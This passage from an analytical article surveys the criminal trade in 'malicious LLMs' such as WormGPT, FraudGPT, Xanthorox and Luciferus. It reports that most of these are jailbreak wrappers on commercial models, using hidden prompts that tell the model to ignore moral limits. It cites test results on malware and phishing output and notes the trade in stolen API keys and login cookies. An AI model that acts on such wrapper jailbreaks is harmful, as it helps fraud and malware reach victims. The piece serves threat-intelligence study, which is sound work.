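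KELA's count of jailbreak discussions rose by about half in 2024, and the CrimeBB researchers likewise saw jailbreaking of mainstream models largely replace talk of criminal AI tools over the same period. More discussion doesn't necessarily mean more success, because when a jailbreak lasts only a week, the people who used it will return to ask for another.

### Successes that nobody posts about

Successful users may keep quiet, so even a larger collection could miss them, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't see invitation-only groups or private conversations, and they say some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube.

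The undercover analysts on these forums may make criminal AI tools look more popular than they are. An analyst who wants to know about FraudGPT will ask whether anyone has tried it, as a curious buyer would. Such questions would add to the number of posts about these tools but not to the reports of success.

Some serious misuse has come to light outside the forums. Both papers cite Anthropic's 2025 report of an espionage campaign it uncovered, in which state-sponsored hackers used the company's AI to automate parts of the work. Such a group would be unlikely to discuss its tools on a forum like Hackforums.

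Hughes and colleagues respond to the worry that successes with AI go unreported by noting that forum members sell whatever works. If AI were giving members real gains, the researchers would expect a visible secondary market in tools, adaptations and guides, especially since AI is a good selling point and anyone would gain status by showing a repeatable method. They looked for AI services to set up servers, run networks of hacked computers or launch attacks that knock websites offline, and found no such market. Members did share methods for spam sites and romance scams, where AI was making a difference, so the forums don't conceal everything that works.

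This argument is good for specialised criminal tools but weaker for AI as a whole. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' own AI agents. There is little business in reselling a method when an ordinary subscription works as well, although the forums have an active trade in the subscriptions. Flashpoint also sees more offenders running AI tools on their own machines, so they have less reason to ask for help in public. Criminals who succeeded with either mainstream or locally run tools would leave very little on a forum for researchers to count.

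## What the tools sold on the forums turned out to be

Some researchers have bought or dissected the products as well as reading forum threads about them. Adverts and demo videos show only what the seller wants people to believe. Access to a product lets researchers check whether it responds to prompts, but to identify the model behind it, they usually need its source code, its network traffic or help from the company that owns the model. Researchers have inspected few products this thoroughly.

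### Four kinds of product

The rarest kind of product is a model that the seller hosts and has at least partly trained for crime. The original WormGPT is still the best candidate, though the evidence is mostly its seller's word. WormGPT was the only criminal LLM that Trend Micro had found by May 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024).

*В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a story in the Russian business daily Kommersant, describes a wrapper whose source code leaked. Analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that it was built on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The model ran with hidden instructions to act like an AI without restrictions, and it retold public articles about cybersecurity. The product worked, but it was largely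 a fraud. Its advert had promised viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, a feature that didn't exist. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. This is some of the firmest evidence about any of these products, because the analysts could read the code.

BlackhatGPT was a jailbreak service for a commercial model, but its seller presented it as a new criminal LLM and published videos of it writing malware. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a May 2024 report from Trend Micro's research arm, says researchers connected to an address visible in one video and found a plain interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's model. EscapeGPT and LoopGPT were much the same, but their sellers said in their adverts that they were jailbreak services.

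Some sellers took payment and delivered nothing. TrendAI listed FraudGPT as a possible scam or a botched project. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues paid for ten products and received seven. FraudGPT, WormGPT and BlackhatGPT never arrived, although their websites promised to email access automatically after payment and BlackhatGPT had a working demo.

The WormGPT order may have gone to an impostor. WormGPT's seller, Last, ended sales on 8 August 2023, but the cryptocurrency addresses that Lin and colleagues linked to WormGPT received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September. Either Last kept accepting money for five weeks after ending sales, or some of it went to someone else using the name.

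### Why buyers can't tell them apart

All of these products look like a text box. The seller can hide the model's name, and almost any chatbot could have written the malware shown in a screenshot.

Researchers without access to the tools have had to rely on circumstantial evidence. In 2023 Sancho and Ciancaglini saw one Telegram reseller offer FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT within days of each other. Three cost between $90 and $110 a month, DarkGPT cost $200 for lifetime access, and it was unclear how they differed. The researchers argued that a single custom model would take a dedicated team months to build, so four at once were very unlikely to be real. This is a good argument that the tools were not the custom models advertised, but it doesn't show whether customers got a wrapper around an existing model or nothing.

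The confusion also discourages anyone from building something better. A seller who had trained a real criminal model would have trouble proving it, and would be competing with people who need only a web page to make the same claim.

### What the products could do in 2023

Lin and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, on data from 2023, and counted 212 malicious LLM applications. Only 14 were commercial services. The other 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can customise a chatbot. The researchers identified eight underlying models, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the public chatbots.

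Researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and sent each one 31 requests for malware, phishing emails and fake websites, making every request three times. The requests came from the sellers' own adverts, so the products should have done well.

| Service | Price | What was behind it | Malware requests that produced code that compiled | Email requests that produced a readable phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
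| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | 27% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 | 21% | 87% |
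| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, but their results for code ranged from 67% to 5%, so the jailbreak made a large difference. BadGPT seems to have had no jailbreak, so its customers were paying $120 a month for a model with its guardrails still on. XXXGPT's result supports the account of the XSS member who couldn't get the demo to produce malware.

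The identifications of EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT are less certain than the rest. For these, the researchers trained a program to identify which of six candidate models had written a piece of text. The program had precision and recall of 0.87, and its results agreed with clues in the products' traffic and descriptions.

In a harder test, the researchers asked the products for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Seven of the generated exploits did work against a deliberately vulnerable training program, so the products could write textbook attacks.

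The phishing emails weren't especially convincing either. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the emails written by these tools as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The gap was wider for fake websites, at 73% and 58%. Participants couldn't see sender addresses or links, so the survey tested only the content. This is better evidence than Kelley's impression of a single WormGPT email, but the survey didn't include WormGPT, and much stronger models have since replaced all of these tools.

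By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they used that January, and the websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT had shut down. But 24 of the 25 adverts the researchers had collected were still up, so anyone counting adverts would have overestimated what criminals could use.

### Why sellers settled on jailbreaks

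In its May 2024 report, TrendAI concluded that criminals had largely given up training their own models. Training is expensive, and criminals adopt new technology only when it earns more than what they already have. A jailbreak service needs little more than an account with an AI company, a working jailbreak and a website. The seller gets a strong model without training it or paying for the hardware to run it. The account may also be somebody else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys.

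Customers paid for an anonymous connection, a promise of privacy and a jailbreak that the seller kept up to date. The updates had some value because forum users found that jailbreaks soon stopped working.

The AI company can end such a service by blocking its accounts or repairing the guardrails. Retiring an old model can have the same effect, as it did for WolfGPT. A seller who runs an open-weight model avoids all three risks but has to pay for computing and, at least until recently, had to offer customers a weaker model.

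By January 2026 the trade had become steadier. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, report that new brands no longer appeared every week and that a handful of established sellers had lasted. Jailbreak services still dominated, and the researchers found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They say criminal AI has moved from experimentation to "industrialization". That is a strong word, because the trade depends on models from companies that are trying to shut it down.

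Flashpoint, by contrast, reports that "cybercrime-trained" tools for local use were widely available in the first half of 2026. The two accounts cover different months and may also use different definitions. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on malware has a cybercrime-trained tool without having built a model from scratch. TrendAI had itself predicted in 2024 that cheaper training and better open models would make a second WormGPT more likely. Open-weight models now achieve results comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, according to an estimate in the Russian study reported by Kommersant. If that estimate is right, sellers have less reason to use closed models and put up with blocked accounts.

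### Xanthorox

Xanthorox has been checked more than any other recent product. Its developer announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it on forums the following February, claiming to have built custom models that ran on dedicated servers and didn't depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Xanthorox AI emerges as a new malicious threat in cybercrime communities* (2025) covered the first report on it, by SlashNext, the company that had publicised WormGPT. Varonis, another security company, repeated the developer's claim as fact, calling Xanthorox "a self-hosted, customizable AI system".

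Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox, a $300-a-month chatbot, for *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote clear and effective malicious code on request, but it couldn't reach the internet or the dark web and had no information about fairly recent vulnerabilities. Its hidden instructions were to disregard moral constraints and play a flirtatious woman. The researchers wondered why a self-hosted model would need such a jailbreak.

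When asked which model it was, the Xanthorox chatbot named Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models against the rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group later reported that several commercial and third-party AI products powered Xanthorox, and that Google had taken action against all the accounts and projects it could identify.

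Privacy was one of the developer's main selling points, but customers' requests had been going to Google. The developer also described the product as a tool for ethical hacking and threatened to ban anyone who made phishing sites, perhaps partly to avoid Google's attention. Sancho and colleagues suspected that the product lacked internet access for the same reason, since Google would more easily notice a service that browses criminal websites.

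Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) still listed Xanthorox among the main criminal tools, although the company didn't report testing whether it worked. A seller that offers several models through one interface can keep operating after losing one supplier.

### Later WormGPTs and other products of 2026

Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots trading on the WormGPT name and thought the chance that any of them descended from the original was "vanishingly small". One website was seeking investors and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 of them, which they doubted. According to Rapid7, the newer versions share no code with the original and are often wrappers around Grok, xAI's commercial model, or Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rapid7 doesn't explain how anyone established this. Criminals can also get much the same thing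 free from KawaiiGPT, a program that passes requests to Gemini and two Chinese models.

Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that its sellers marketed to criminals on the open web with "no filters, no guardrails", also used Grok. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the security company ThreatDown found Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

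MessiahGPT's seller made larger claims. The advert on BreachForums described a model trained from scratch on dark-web archives and leaked documents, with no notion of harm or illegality. Customers got 50 free queries and could then subscribe from $8 a month. *Weaponized AI*, published by the security company Trellix in August 2026, establishes only that the service was live and that somebody was promoting it. The report states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbreak of an existing model, but concedes that outsiders can't verify the technical claims. It doesn't mention trying any of the free queries. The advert compares MessiahGPT with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, which are odd choices for comparison if the model is as advanced as claimed.

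Luciferus appeared on Exploit on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, twenty times as many as Last had claimed for WormGPT's model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The forum advert listed plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the product's website listed them under different names at $22 to about $47.

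Sophos tested Luciferus' cheapest plan with one request for a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Luciferus returned source code and an explanation in Russian, but the analysts didn't run the code. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes such services as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. One untested answer is weak evidence for that, though it confirms that Luciferus would answer an openly criminal request.

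Some sellers exaggerate less than others. In an advert on Exploit that Trellix also found, the seller of APEX-AI called the $100-a-month tool "regular artificial intelligence" and warned that serious work would still take skill.

### Offenders who use mainstream models directly

Forum members were right to doubt many of these products. But that isn't very reassuring, because AI companies' own reports of misuse are strong evidence that criminals don't need a special tool.

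In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. According to CoinGeek, the victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code is an ordinary commercial product, so its users don't need to trust an anonymous seller on Telegram.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified COINBAIT, a ready-made phishing site that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal logins. Traces in the code suggested it was built with Lovable, a mainstream service that builds websites from written descriptions. Google linked part of this activity to a known group of financially motivated offenders. COINBAIT is closer than most cases to the kind of fraud FraudGPT's seller had promised to help with.

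AI companies can see requests that forum researchers can't, but they see only their own customers and choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how common such misuse is. Hughes and colleagues found no sign in their forum data that the methods of the extortion case had spread through the wider underground. Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against assuming that ordinary criminals can do what state-backed spies do with Claude. Their warning is no reason to dismiss these two cases, since extortion and stolen cryptocurrency logins are ordinary crime.

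Guardrails may not offer much protection against such users. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, found in 2026 that guardrails accomplished little in the cases it examined. It saw one offender switch to an uncensored model.

Criminals who don't want an account in their own name can buy a stolen one. Trellix found a buyer on Exploit who paid between 50 cents and $35 for the browser cookies that keep someone logged in to Claude, depending on the plan and the remaining usage. A reseller could add a large markup and still undercut the $300 a month that Xanthorox charged for a disguised Gemini.
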